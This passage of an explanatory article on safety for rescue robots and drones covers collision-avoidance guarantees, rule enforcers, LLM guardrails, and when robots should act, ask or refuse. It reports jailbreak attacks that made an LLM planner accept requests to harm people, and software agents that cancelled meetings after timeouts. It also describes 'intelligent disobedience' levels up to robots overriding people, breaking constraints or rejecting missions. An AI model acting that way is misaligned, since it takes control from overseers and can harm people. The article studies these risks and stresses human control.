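The top four rows suggest that a hard constraint is worth having when the drone has accurate information. The last row, where SANDO had to find the obstacles itself, is closer to what a rescue drone would face. SANDO often detected them too late, and this was the main cause of its collisions. Infobae's *Drones con rutas inteligentes, la nueva apuesta del MIT* (2026) reported that SANDO had no crashes in any environment tested. That is true of the simulated courses where nothing moved and of those where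 the simulator supplied the positions of moving obstacles, but SANDO did crash in runs where it had to find moving obstacles itself. The simulated camera looked only forwards, however, so the test was harder in that respect than flying with the real drone's all-round laser scanner.

That drone made 12 flights among moving obstacles without hitting anything, with all its sensing and computing on board. In four flights it shared an area of 8 by 8 metres with one obstacle, a foam block on wheels in three of them and a person wandering around in the other. In the remaining eight it crossed an area of 8 by 20 metres with five foam obstacles moving at about 0.5 m/s. Twelve flights are a small sample, and one came closer to a collision than the others. In that one, the tracking software first recognised an obstacle only 1.2 seconds before the closest approach. Over the next two and a half seconds,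 78% of the drone's attempts to find a new path failed, and it kept to its previous one.

SANDO's guarantee is a mathematical proof that rests on several assumptions. One is that the drone follows its planned path exactly, or at least within the allowance for errors. Kondo and colleagues set that allowance at 0.3 m, but the average error in locating an obstacle was about 0.3 m in the flights where they could measure it, and 0.43 m for the walking person. They state that the guarantee doesn't strictly hold on the real drone. The flights are evidence that the method works when some of its assumptions are slightly broken, but this evidence is less certain than a proof.

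The speed assumption is harder to satisfy at a disaster. The limit in the real flights was 0.6 m/s, less than half an ordinary walking pace. A falling brick exceeds that within two centimetres and reaches about 4.4 m/s after a metre. If the designer raised the limit to 4.4 m/s, the drone would have to keep 4.4 m clear around every tracked object when planning one second ahead, and it would find no corridor through a stairwell. Kondo and colleagues accept that high limits eventually leave the drone no route. For very fast obstacles, they suggest relying more on predictions of their paths, but the drone's safety would then depend on those predictions.

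The proof also leaves a gap for falling debris. It covers objects that the drone is already tracking as moving and objects that emerge from unseen space. A broken slab hanging from the ceiling is neither, because the drone has already seen it and mapped it as part of the building. Until the tracker detects that the slab has begun to fall, the planner leaves no room for its movement. Infobae mentions shifting rubble and falling branches as changes that SANDO could react to. It may well react to some of them, but they are among the hazards for which its guarantee is weakest.

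### Enforcing rules about actions

Many prohibitions concern conduct that limits on distance and speed don't prevent, such as filming a casualty without warning or starting a job without the required approval. The SLEEC rules, written with "when", "then" and "unless", cover this kind of conduct, and De Sanctis and colleagues have built a program that enforces them while the robot works.

The enforcer runs in a loop alongside the robot's own software. It collects facts from the sensors, such as the room temperature or whether a patient is exercising, and feeds them into an executable model of the rules. The model determines whether any rule applies and what it requires. If a rule requires something, the enforcer sends the robot a task that takes priority over whatever it had planned. Once the robot reaches a stable point where it can safely change what it is doing, its ordinary software carries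 out the task.

The enforcer responds to the situation itself, so it can make the robot call for help even if the planner hasn't proposed it. A monitor that only checks proposals can block a bad action, but it can't correct an omission, because there is no proposal to block.

De Sanctis and colleagues tested the enforcer on an invented scenario in which a humanoid robot helps patients with diabetes at a rehabilitation centre. The robot leads exercises, delivers meals and receives heart-rate and glucose data from each patient's smartwatch. It must follow nine rules. For example, if a patient asks for food between meals, the robot explains why they can't eat yet. If the patient's glucose is low, it instead brings an approved snack and tells a nurse. The researchers found that the enforcer kept the robot to its rules and added negligible running time, both in simulation and on a real robot.

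That result is encouraging about speed, since a slow check would be useless on a moving robot, but it is weaker evidence about rescue work. The rehabilitation robot gets its facts from a watch on the patient's wrist and from conversation, while a robot in a collapsed building may not know whether the person in front of it is conscious. The test also measured only whether the robot followed the nine rules, not whether the rules were good.

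One of the nine shows why the difference matters. Before a training session, the robot closes the door for patients who care about privacy. If the room is too warm, it asks whether the door may stay open. Under the last exception in the printed rule, the robot should do nothing if it has not asked for permission. The researchers' convention is that the last true exception takes precedence, so a robot that hasn't asked yet would do nothing, and would therefore never ask. This may be a slip in the printed wording that the working model doesn't share, but an enforcer would apply such a rule every time.

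De Sanctis and colleagues name three cases where a robot could still behave unacceptably. It may have been given no rules, the rules may leave something out, or the robot may fail to carry out the enforcer's commands. The third case follows from the design, because the enforcer acts through the robot's own software and can't intervene if that software has frozen. A rescue robot would also need a cruder safeguard, such as a circuit that brings it to a controlled halt without going through the main computer.

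### Checking a language model's plan

A language model can turn an order such as "check the offices for anyone left behind" into a sequence of steps. The monitor then has to check the whole plan, and the rules that matter depend on what is in the building. For example, "Don't harm anyone" restricts the robot more in a corridor where somebody is lying on the floor than in an empty one.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor called RoboGuard that works out these consequences for each scene. The designer gives RoboGuard a description of the robot and a few general rules. In the experiments, the rules were to respect privacy, avoid physically harming anyone and avoid potentially hazardous areas. While the robot works, RoboGuard also receives the robot's map, which lists the places it can reach and the objects and people near each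 one.

A second language model reads the rules and the map and reasons step by step about what each rule means for the places on the map. If the map shows a chemical spill in the laboratory, for example, the model might derive from the rule about hazardous areas that the robot must never go to the laboratory. It writes this constraint in temporal logic, a formal notation with operators such as "always" and "until". Conventional software, with no language model involved, then turns the constraints into a chart of permitted and forbidden states and checks the proposed plan against it step by step. If the plan passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes behaviour that satisfies the constraints.

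The second model writes the constraints and does not receive the user's orders, so someone who gets the planner to produce a harmful plan has not influenced the constraints. The logical check can also be proved to reject every plan that breaks them. Any remaining failures come from constraints that the second model got wrong or left out. In some trials, for instance, it had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool.

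Ravichandran and colleagues concentrated on deliberate attacks, in which someone words a request to get around the planner's safety training. They wrote 70 harmful requests, such as to run into a person, block an emergency exit or enter a forbidden area, and tried each in three simulated settings. Both the planner and RoboGuard used GPT-4o, a model that is now well out of date.

| Test in simulation | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
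|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks completed | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful requests carried out when asked for plainly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful requests carried out under a simple attack | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Harmful requests carried out under a stronger attack | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| The same, when the attacker could also probe RoboGuard | Not applicable | 2.5% to 5.2% |

On a real wheeled robot, the stronger attack succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it, and the robot still completed its ten safe tasks. When the second model wrote its constraints without step-by-step reasoning, the success rate of attacks in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

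These results strongly support separating the monitor from the planner, because GPT-4o protected the robot far better as an isolated checker than as a planner taking orders. They are less informative about honest mistakes, which are probably the more common danger at a disaster. The safe tasks were also easy, such as finding objects and inspecting harmless areas, and the researchers did not test whether RoboGuard would let a robot do something risky for a good reason.

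### Different jobs need different rules

A rescue robot with RoboGuard's three rules would be useless. The test counted entering a hazardous area as a harmful act, but fire services use robots to enter such areas. Almost every room on the map of a burning warehouse is potentially hazardous, so the second model would derive a ban on entering each of them, and the robot would stay outside.

Deleting the rule would also be a mistake, because the robot might then drive into a lift shaft. The designer has to replace the rule with limits that suit the job. The 2-metre limit below comes from DARPA's triage contest, and the other examples are illustrative.

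| Job | Where the robot may go | What replaces the ban on hazardous areas |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting an ordinary office | Anywhere not marked as hazardous | Nothing: the ban suits this job |
| Searching a collapsed building | Damaged rooms and stairs | No crossing a floor with people known to be beneath it unless the commander approves |
| Scouting a gas leak | Rooms where gas is present | No switching on any tool that could make a spark |
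| Inspecting a damaged reactor | Areas of high radiation | Turn back while the electronics can still survive the way out |
| Assessing casualties | Anywhere inside the site boundary | A ground robot comes no nearer than 2 metres to a casualty |

The other two rules also need changes. "Respect privacy" might stop a robot from filming an injured person whom a medic needs to see, so a rule about where the pictures may be sent would work better. "Avoid harming anyone" can stay, but at a disaster it needs a risk limit like the one a designer would set for a cracked floor. Without that limit, the robot could never move near a person.

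Somebody also has to tell the monitor which set of rules is in force. If anyone who gives the robot orders could do this by typing "this is a rescue", an attacker could do the same and remove RoboGuard's protection. The command to change rules should therefore reach the monitor through a separate channel that only the incident commander or the manufacturer can use. In the system De Sanctis and colleagues describe, each rule can carry a label for the setting in which it applies, such as a hospital or a restaurant, or day or night. A rescue robot could carry sets of rules labelled "fire", "collapse" and "training" in the same way. The enforcer can also load revised rules while the robot is running, which would help if a gas leak started during a search.

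### When the monitor shares the planner's mistake

All these methods depend on the robot's information about its surroundings. If the planner and the monitor use the same faulty data, the monitor may allow the mistake it is supposed to catch.

In Or's example of how this could happen, a warehouse robot travels at 1.2 m/s and needs 0.95 m to stop. A pallet blocks part of its view, so it can confirm that only the next 0.8 m is clear, but an out-of-date map shows the whole aisle as clear. The planner proposes a shortcut through the aisle. A filter that looks for malicious instructions approves the shortcut because moving to a pallet isn't malicious. The motor controller also approves it because it uses the same map. The robot drives into the pallet while every program runs normally and raises no alarm, which Or calls a silent failure.

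Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in RoboGuard, which needs an accurate map. When they ordered their robot to find a person and run into them, the map was empty at first, so RoboGuard had no constraint to apply and let the robot explore. As soon as the robot added a person to the map, RoboGuard produced a constraint. That worked well in a building where people were in plain sight. In a collapsed building, a person under the rubble may never appear on the map, and the rule "don't harm anyone" would then produce no constraint to protect them.

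Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous move once in a hundred moves, and the monitor misses one in a hundred of these. If the two errors are unrelated, a dangerous move gets through once in 10,000 moves. But if both errors come from the same bad map, the monitor misses nearly all the planner's mistakes, and a dangerous move gets through almost once in a hundred. The monitor would then add very little protection, even though its results on accurate maps would look excellent.

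The obvious remedy is to give the monitor its own sensors. A bumper that cuts the motors on contact doesn't need a map, and neither does a simple range sensor wired directly to the brakes. The sensors should also fail in different circumstances. Dense smoke can blind both a camera and a laser scanner, so a second scanner would help less than a radar, which works through smoke.

The monitor can also check the data before it checks the action. For this check, Or recommends testing whether the sensors are healthy, whether their readings agree and whether they are recent enough. A person walking at 1 m/s moves 2 metres in two seconds, so a monitor might refuse to let a robot drive at speed using a map that is two seconds old. When the data fail this test, the monitor should withhold approval even if the proposed action looks safe. This check will make the robot stop more often, which is another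 reason to think carefully about what it does when it stops.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping does not protect a robot on a burning floor or a spacecraft drifting close to another. It can also hurt people directly. A robot arm that goes limp when the power is cut may drop a beam on the person it was being used to free.

A drone has to hover instead, and Kondo and colleagues point out that hovering keeps it safe only temporarily. Each SANDO plan ends with the drone at rest in a spot that no obstacle can reach before the plan runs out. If the drone can't find a new path by then, it stays where it is, and an obstacle may then drift into it. This never happened in the eight flights with five moving obstacles. The longest wait for a new plan in those flights was 0.7 seconds, but a rescue drone in a crowded stairwell might wait much longer.

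Some methods avoid this problem, but only under favourable conditions. Kondo and colleagues cite a method by Wu and colleagues that keeps a drone safe indefinitely by letting it fly away from whatever approaches. It works only if the drone is faster than every obstacle and has open space to escape into. Other planners can guarantee that a safe plan now will always lead to another safe plan later, but they need the mission's end time to be fixed in advance, and a search has no fixed end.

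A designer can at least require the monitor to check the fallback as well as the action, and to approve a move only if the robot could still reach safety afterwards. For example, suppose a drone is flying down a tunnel with ten minutes of battery left, four minutes from the entrance. Each further minute inwards uses a minute of battery and adds a minute to the flight back. If the drone must land with a minute of battery to spare, it can go on for two and a half minutes, after which it has seven and a half minutes of battery and needs six and a half to get out. A monitor that checked only for obstacles would let it continue until its only fallback was to land in the tunnel.

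The right fallback can also change during a job. A ground robot that loses track of its position near the entrance might stop and wait for the crew to fetch it. Deeper in, retracing its tracks might be better, since that ground held its weight a few minutes earlier, but the monitor should still check the route for fresh debris. For a servicing spacecraft at close range, the safe choice may be to back away along a path the team planned beforehand. The monitor should block the approach from starting unless there is enough propellant for both the job and the retreat.

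## When should a robot act, ask or wait?

When a monitor blocks an action, the robot can ask a person to decide instead of stopping or turning back. It may need to ask about a staircase at first, then be free to choose for itself once the operator has seen the stairs. Engineers call this adjustable autonomy, meaning that the robot can decide more or less for itself as control of particular decisions passes between robot and person during the mission.

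When a robot asks its operator for help, the search stops until she answers. She has to interrupt other work, look at the picture and work out what the problem is, and she may still get the answer wrong.

### Weighing a question against a delay

The basic rule is that the robot should ask when the expected loss from acting alone exceeds the cost of the delay plus the expected loss from the operator's own errors. If L is the loss from a wrong decision, pᵣ the robot's chance of making one, pₕ the operator's chance, c the cost of a minute's delay and t the wait in minutes, the robot should ask if

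pᵣ × L > c × t + pₕ × L

Suppose a robot comes to a doorway half blocked by a leaning cupboard. If it squeezes through and brings the cupboard down, it loses its only way out, which the designer scores as a loss of 200 minutes of searching. The robot has a 5% chance of misjudging the gap, so the expected loss from acting alone is 10 minutes. The operator would take four minutes to answer and has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the expected loss from asking is 4 + 2 = 6 minutes, and the robot should ask. If the link is down and an answer would take 20 minutes, the expected loss from asking is 22 minutes and the robot should decide for itself. The two expected losses are equal when the wait is eight minutes.

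An overconfident robot asks for help too rarely. If it put its chance of error at 2% when the true figure was 5%, the expected loss from acting alone would seem to be only 4, and it wouldn't ask. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes a simpler method from earlier research, in which the machine hands over control whenever its uncertainty is high. This method ignores how much harm a wrong choice could do, so a robot might interrupt its operator to choose between two equally safe routes.

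### Why prohibited actions stay out of the sum

The calculation is unsuitable for prohibitions because it weighs every action against the alternatives. Suppose a robot may not cross a floor with people known to be beneath it unless the incident commander approves. A designer might score a collapse as a loss of 2,000 units. With the same error rates as before, crossing without approval has an expected loss of 100 units, while asking has an expected loss of 20 units plus one for each minute of waiting. If the expected wait is longer than 80 minutes, the calculation favors crossing without approval, which the rule prohibits.

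But a radio failure doesn't make the people under the floor any safer. If the designer raised the score for a collapse, a longer outage would still outweigh it, and anyone able to jam the radio could cause one. The designer should therefore remove prohibited actions from the list before the robot compares scores, and the robot should never treat silence as approval.

While it waits, the robot can still back away to ground that has already held its weight, photograph the slab from another angle, look for a way round, or search rooms it is already allowed to enter. It can also drive back to where the radio last worked and send its question from there. These steps reduce what is lost by waiting, and some give the commander better evidence.

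However, they still use battery charge, which a robot can't recover by retracing its path, and moving about under a loose ceiling is risky. If the robot has only enough power left to get out, it should leave and report which rooms it didn't search. The delay would be much harder to accept if somebody were knocking beyond the slab, but whether a robot may ever break a rule to save a life is a separate question from how long it has been waiting.

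### Asking with a time limit

For permitted actions, asking, waiting a few minutes and then acting is an obvious compromise, but it can go badly. Scerri and his co-authors learned this from Electric Elves, a set of software assistants that ten people in a research group at the University of Southern California used in the second half of 2000. Each user's assistant, called Friday, rescheduled meetings, offered its user as a speaker and ordered lunch. Friday often had to predict whether its user would reach a meeting on time from little more than the user's location.

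The first version of the assistant Friday learned from examples when to decide alone and when to ask. When it asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room with no news. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision itself. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its time ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give, and cancelled his meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. A Friday also postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, without accounting for the nuisance to everyone else.

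The basic fault of the time limit was that Friday asked because it was badly placed to decide, and five minutes without an answer didn't make it any better placed. Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a sequence of steps planned in advance, called a transfer-of-control strategy. H means that a human controls the decision, A means that the software agent controls it, and D means a change of plan that allows more time, such as postponing the meeting. H(5)A means "ask, and decide alone if there is no answer in five minutes".

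The blocked doorway example shows how much the choice of strategy can matter. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the operator answers after four minutes. Otherwise the link has failed, and she can't answer until 20 minutes have passed. Under strategy D, the robot searches a nearby room while it waits. The detour adds a penalty of 1 unit but reduces the penalty for waiting to a quarter of a unit per minute.

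| Strategy | Cost if she answers in 4 minutes | Cost if the link has failed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: act at once | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| H: ask and wait as long as it takes | 6 | 22 | 10.8 |
| H(5)A: ask, then act alone after 5 minutes | 6 | 15 | 8.7 |
| H(5)DH: ask, then search nearby after 5 minutes while still waiting | 6 | 11.75 | 7.7 |

Asking and then waiting indefinitely for an answer is worse than never asking, but asking is worthwhile if the robot limits how long it waits. The last strategy performs best and leaves the decision with the operator throughout, so the robot could use it for an action that needs approval.

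Scerri and colleagues also worked out that an agent should take back a decision it has handed to a person once the expected harm from further waiting exceeds the difference in quality between the person's decision and its own. If each minute of waiting does the same harm and the chance of an answer in the next minute is constant, this comparison stays the same, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting. Neither condition is likely to hold at a disaster. A trapped person weakens, so later minutes do more harm than earlier ones, and a long silence suggests that the link is broken. Gaining time helps most when the chance of an answer is moderate, because extra time makes little difference if the person would answer promptly anyway or would never answer.

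The revised Friday computed the best next step for each of 2,800 possible situations per meeting, and could not postpone a meeting more than three times. Over seven months, the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, software made at least half of the postponements without being told to. The researchers judged its decisions consistently sensible, but they had also built and used the system, and a missed meeting is much less serious than a failure in a collapsed building. Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004), in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, later applied the same strategies to large numbers of drones supervised by only a few people.

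Electric Elves also kept prohibitions separate from the harms it weighed against benefits. Users could forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime or acting without the user in the last five minutes before a meeting. The software ruled out every strategy that would break a ban, then chose the best of the rest. If the bans left no permitted action in some situation, the software treated that situation as forbidden too and avoided any step that might lead to it. A rescue robot with this feature would not drive into a corridor if it might later need approval to leave and be unable to ask for it. But the software allowed no chance of reaching a forbidden situation, so a designer would have to relax this rule for a damaged building, as with other zero-risk rules.

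### When nobody can answer

If the link fails, the robot needs a response that somebody chose beforehand, such as landing on the spot, as DARPA's rules advise for small drones indoors, or heading back towards base, as the CSIRO robots did. Many outdoor drones climb to a set height and fly back to their take-off point. Each of the common responses has a weakness:

| Response | Where it works well | What can go wrong |
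|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | A ground robot on a firm floor, during a short dropout | The robot may have stopped in the very spot the radio can't reach |
| Land | A small drone indoors | It may come down on a casualty or where nobody can fetch it |
| Retrace the route until the signal returns | A ground robot behind thick walls | Debris may have fallen on the route since |
| Return to the start | A drone in open air | It may hit something on the way or run out of power |
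| Carry on with the task | A search that needs no further approvals | Nobody can correct or stop it |

A designer can combine these responses to a lost signal in a sequence. A ground robot might wait ten seconds in case the signal has only dropped briefly, retrace its route until it reconnects, wait there for five minutes and then drive home.

A robot whose operator is busy with another machine has much the same problem as one that has lost its link. Crandall and Goodrich, in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, treat neglect as a kind of communication delay that the operator chooses. A teleoperated robot can be very effective while it has the operator's attention but becomes useless almost as soon as she turns away. A fully autonomous robot is less effective at its best but stays at that level when neglected. A robot that follows waypoints marked on a map falls between the two, and its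 effectiveness declines gradually. Software that helps a robot cope with a busy operator should therefore also help it cope with a lost link. However, a lost link also prevents the operator from using the stop button, which she can still press when she is busy.

A robot that loses contact can reasonably have more discretion over its route, because it now has to choose one itself. But losing contact shouldn't give it permission to do things that needed approval a minute earlier. Friday's time limit gave this kind of permission when it allowed the weekly meeting to be cancelled because of a missed message.

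### Who should switch the controls?

While the link works, either the operator or the software could decide when to switch control between them. Researchers at the University of Birmingham in England compared the two arrangements, starting with operators who did all the switching.

In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016), 24 people drove a simulated robot through a maze and back, and 23 of them produced usable data. Each person did one run by joystick, one by clicking destinations for the robot to reach by itself, and one in which they could switch between the two with a button. In one part of the maze, the researchers added noise to the robot's laser scanner, which made the robot navigate badly. In another, they handed the operator ten cards showing pairs of three-dimensional shapes and asked whether each pair matched, which made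 driving hard.

People who could switch between the joystick and self-driving finished fastest. They averaged 0.57 collisions, compared with 0.61 when the robot drove itself and 2.43 with the joystick alone. Most of the joystick collisions happened while people were trying to drive and do the cards at the same time. Participants found switching harder work than letting the robot drive, but easier than steering all the way. The experiment was designed in a way that favoured switching, because the maze had a stretch where each single method was bound to perform poorly. The results are still useful evidence that trained people recognise such stretches and switch in time.

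Operators varied in how often they switched between driving the robot and letting it drive itself. *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation* (Chiou, 2017) describes one who switched 37 times in a single run, briefly taking the joystick at sharp corners where he thought the robot drove poorly. Frequent switching wasn't associated with better scores, so some of it was probably personal preference.

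In the later research, Chiou and colleagues added software that could also switch modes. It compared the robot's progress towards its goal with that of a good route planner, and changed the mode if the robot fell too far behind. Sixteen of the earlier participants returned to the same maze seven months later. Then 12 people, eight of whom had taken part before, drove a real robot round a university building to look for hazard signs and "victims". A toy meerkat represented a living victim and a teddy bear a dead one. The table gives average times in seconds.

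| Who controls the mode | First test, simulated robot, 23 people | Second test, simulated robot, 16 people | Third test, real robot, 12 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: joystick throughout | 429.6 | | 366.3 |
| Nobody: robot drives throughout | 483.9 | | |
| Operator | 413.6 | 418.5 (from the first test) | 327.9 |
| Software | | 392.3 | |
| Either | | 374.2 | 349.5 |

In simulation, letting both the operator and the software switch saved 44 seconds compared with letting only the operator switch, and participants found it less tiring. But they had driven the maze before, so practice could explain some of the gain. When both could switch, the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run. Several participants said they could concentrate on the cards because they trusted the robot to do something sensible if they ignored it.

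The advantage disappeared with the real robot. Operators who switched control themselves were clearly faster than those with only a joystick, but when the software could switch too, the times didn't differ reliably from either. People sometimes drove off the planned route to read a hazard sign, or manoeuvred slowly through a narrow gap. The software detected poor progress and took control, and the operators took it back. There were about 15 switches per run, compared with nine when only the operator could switch. Some participants called the software intrusive.

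Chiou and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing two robots that are making no progress. One is idle because its operator is busy, while the other's operator is carefully backing it out of a corner. If the software takes over, it helps the first robot but may cause the second to hit something. The team's software already made an exception for reversing, but a designer can't list every good reason for going slowly. A simpler safeguard would be to let the software take over only when the joystick has been still for some time, and otherwise have it offer help. The Idaho engineers did something similar by making their robot ask before it freed itself.

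### When people step in

Whether a robot should act or ask also depends on who is supervising it. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 novices, 11 people with some background in robotics or AI, and five experienced operators. Participants watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels, using the control software and screens from CSIRO's team in an underground robotics contest. In each tunnel, the robot eventually got stuck or made a poor decision. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by marking a waypoint, and the researchers then ran the simulation forward to measure how much ground the robot covered.

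Novices intervened earliest, usually as soon as the robot stopped or came close to a wall. The other two groups gave it more time to recover. Even one experienced operator later thought they had been too impatient in the second tunnel, because the robot seemed about to correct itself. Experienced operators also directed the robot away from the problem, while the less experienced groups sent it into a narrow passage in the first tunnel.

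The robot covered more ground after experienced or intermediate participants intervened than it did alone, but the difference was not statistically significant for novices. In the third tunnel, the robot did better without help. It made its one poor choice near the end of the mission, when it took a long tunnel it had already explored, and only a few participants noticed.

Under this calculation, asking a novice may only add delay, because the novice may be no more likely than the robot to be right. The robot can't rely on an operator's confidence to identify novices. On a ten-point scale, novices rated their confidence at 7.0, experienced operators at 6.8 and the intermediate group at only 4.2, though eight of the 27 people gave no usable rating.

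Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help explicitly instead of leaving them to notice that it needed some. This preference seemed stronger among novices, but the difference between groups was not statistically significant. Novices may also be the least able to answer the robot's questions, even if they most want to be asked. A robot could give them a few safe options and send harder questions to someone more experienced.

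The study had only five experienced operators, allowed one intervention per tunnel and involved no real danger, so it can't show precisely how much expertise helps. The overall effect of expertise on ground covered was barely statistically significant. The evidence that novices step in early is stronger, and a fire service could use this finding in training by showing new operators recordings of robots that recover by themselves.

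### Does approval check anything?

The doorway example assumed that the operator catches four out of five of the robot's mistakes, which reduces the error rate from 5% to 1%. If she approves whatever the robot proposes, the error rate stays at 5%, and the expected loss from asking is 4 + 10 = 14, compared with 10 for not asking. With a four-minute wait, asking is worthwhile only if she catches more than 40% of the mistakes.

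Some evidence suggests that people under pressure check less than this arrangement requires. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had each participant interact with a robot in an ordinary task and see how it behaved. They then set off fire alarms and artificial smoke, and the participant had to choose whether to follow the robot's directions. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers could stop people from following the robot only by having it make mistakes during the emergency. Even then, some followed it in the wrong direction, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

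The participants may have guessed that the fire was fake, and some may have followed the robot out of politeness or because they thought the experiment required it. They were also young university students, who may trust technology more than most people do. Unlike operators, they hadn't been trained or assigned to check the robot. The experiment is therefore a reason to doubt that approval is always a real check, but it doesn't show how often a fire service's operators would approve a bad request.

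Gabrecht (2016), in *Human factors of semi-autonomous robots for urban search and rescue*, studied people supervising a search robot that made mistakes. In more complex tasks, operators left more of the searching to the robot and missed more of its errors. Only a robot that was right 97% of the time on average gave significantly better results than manual control, and Gabrecht thought no robot of the time was that reliable. When the robot explained itself more fully, people considered it more competent, but the team's performance didn't improve. An operator might therefore approve a well-worded request without checking it any more carefully.

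The same operator could easily distrust a robot too much at one time and approve its actions too quickly at another, so these results need not contradict the distrust that kept Fukushima's operators on manual control. She might refuse to let a robot drive because she has never seen it do so, and later approve a crossing after a glance at the picture when three robots need her attention.

Designers can make approval a more effective check by having the robot ask for it rarely and show the evidence before the recommendation. For the cracked floor, the screen could first show the slab and mark the parts the camera couldn't see, then ask the commander to choose between crossing, going round and waiting. A single "approve" button encourages people to agree quickly. Fire services could also include deliberately bad requests in their exercises and count how many the operators reject. They could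 then use that figure, instead of a guess, in the act-or-ask calculation.

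## May a robot refuse an order, or break a rule to save a life?

Two young hikers climbed the wrong mountain and got lost. One of the volunteers searching for them, whom Mott and Williams call David in *How Can Dog Handlers Help Us Understand the Future of Wilderness Search*, was on his first mission as a dog handler. His dog tried to lead him out of the team's search area and up the next peak, where the men were. The people running the search insisted that the team stay in its assigned area, and David didn't argue. The men eventually got home safely by themselves.

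Another handler, Paul, told the researchers about a search for a missing woman. At about two in the morning he radioed that he was 98% confident his dog was trailing her up towards the continental divide. Witnesses had last seen her heading the opposite way. The command post didn't believe him and, citing safety, ordered him back at once. The woman had gone up to the divide, and she died before anyone found her.

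The dog's case doesn't show that a robot in its place should have kept going. Mott and Williams interviewed only three handlers, and handlers probably remember a search better when the dog was right. The people in charge may also know things that a dog doesn't. Handlers take over from their dogs when lightning, helicopters or other search teams are nearby, and Mott and Williams conclude that searchers must be able to override a robot easily. Nobody knows whether Paul would have reached the woman in time, or whether he would have been hurt on the way.

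A robot generally needs a better justification for breaking a rule than for refusing an order. Refusing means doing less than the operator wants, but a robot that breaks a rule to do more, such as by leaving its assigned area to follow a trail, can end up where nobody expects it and expose people to dangers they haven't agreed to.

### The case for refusing

Trainers teach guide dogs to refuse a command to cross the road when a car is coming. Researchers call this intelligent disobedience, which means deliberately not following an instruction in order to prevent harm. It makes sense because the dog can see the car and its handler can't. A robot's operator may be in a similar position if the robot's sensors detect a drop that doesn't show on her screen.

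Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, list five tests that an order should pass before a robot accepts it. For the order "lift that beam", they would be:

1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to lift a beam?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to lift one?
3. Priority and timing: can it do so right now?
4. Social role: does its relationship to the person giving the order oblige it to obey?
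5. Permissibility: would lifting the beam violate any principle?

Most earlier robots could refuse an order only because they didn't know how to carry it out or weren't able to. Briggs and Scheutz added the last two tests to the software of a small humanoid robot. It accepts ordinary orders from a supervisor but takes some only from an administrator, and it may refuse any order that could harm a person or the robot itself.

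In one demonstration, a person told a robot near an edge to walk forward. The robot refused, explaining that its sonar found no support ahead. The person repeated the order, and the robot objected that it was unsafe. When the person promised to catch it, the robot agreed and walked. Ackerman explains in *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* that the robot should state its reason so that the person can supply any missing information. In another demonstration, for example, the person knew that the wall in front of the robot wasn't solid.

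A firefighter may tell a rescue robot that nobody is under a cracked floor when the robot has no way to check. If he is mistaken, somebody else will suffer for it. One person's word shouldn't be enough to lift a prohibition that protects others, unless that person has the authority to lift it.

At a disaster, the fifth test would also need a risk limit, because the software treats an action as unsafe if it could possibly harm anyone. A robot can refuse an order as dangerous only if it knows about the danger. The demonstration robot initially accepted the order to walk and discovered the edge only because the walking routine switched on its sonar. Briggs and Scheutz present the system as a proof of concept and call for more systematic tests.

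Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue in a later paper that how a robot refuses also matters. *When Robots Say No* (2025) gives the example of a supervisor who asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot could say that it is worried about hurting someone, or that it can't lift the crate safely but can fetch a dolly. A rescue operator would probably find the second answer more useful, because it gives her another way to do the job.

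Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, extends the idea from single orders to the plans behind them. A guide robot might safely take the next turn its handler asks for, but recognise that the route leads to a crossing he can't use. It should propose another route now instead of refusing later. The method has five steps, which Mirsky developed with Peter Stone. A robot in the place of David's dog could have followed them like this:

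1. Know the standing objectives: find the lost men and keep the searchers safe.
2. Understand the current instruction: search the assigned area.
3. Infer the plan behind it: finish this area before starting on another.
4. Check whether the plan fits the objectives: a strong trail leads out of the area, so finishing it first may delay the rescue.
5. Mediate: propose a change of plan, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the instruction to prevent harm.

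The dog could only pull on its lead, but a robot could have sent the command post a thermal picture, its position and an estimate of how reliable the detection was. The command post might then have changed the order, in which case the robot wouldn't have had to disobey it.

Mirsky also describes how a robot's disobedience changes as its autonomy rises from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, a robot can refuse an unsafe command, as a guide dog does at the kerb. At level 3, it can temporarily take control from a person. At level 4, it can break the constraints on its own behaviour. Mirsky's example is a warehouse robot that breaks through the fence round its site to carry explosives away from a fire. At level 5, it could reject its whole mission.

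Guide dogs and some vehicles are already examples of levels 2 and 3. In 2025, Mirsky thought level 4 required a kind of deliberation that was not yet possible. Better software may change that, but it won't necessarily solve another problem Mirsky raises: if a robot can set its safeguards aside, someone may be able to trick it into doing so. Mirsky would therefore define the limits of disobedience clearly, start with cases where the robot and the people share goals, and leave ultimate control with humans.

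### Who has the last word?

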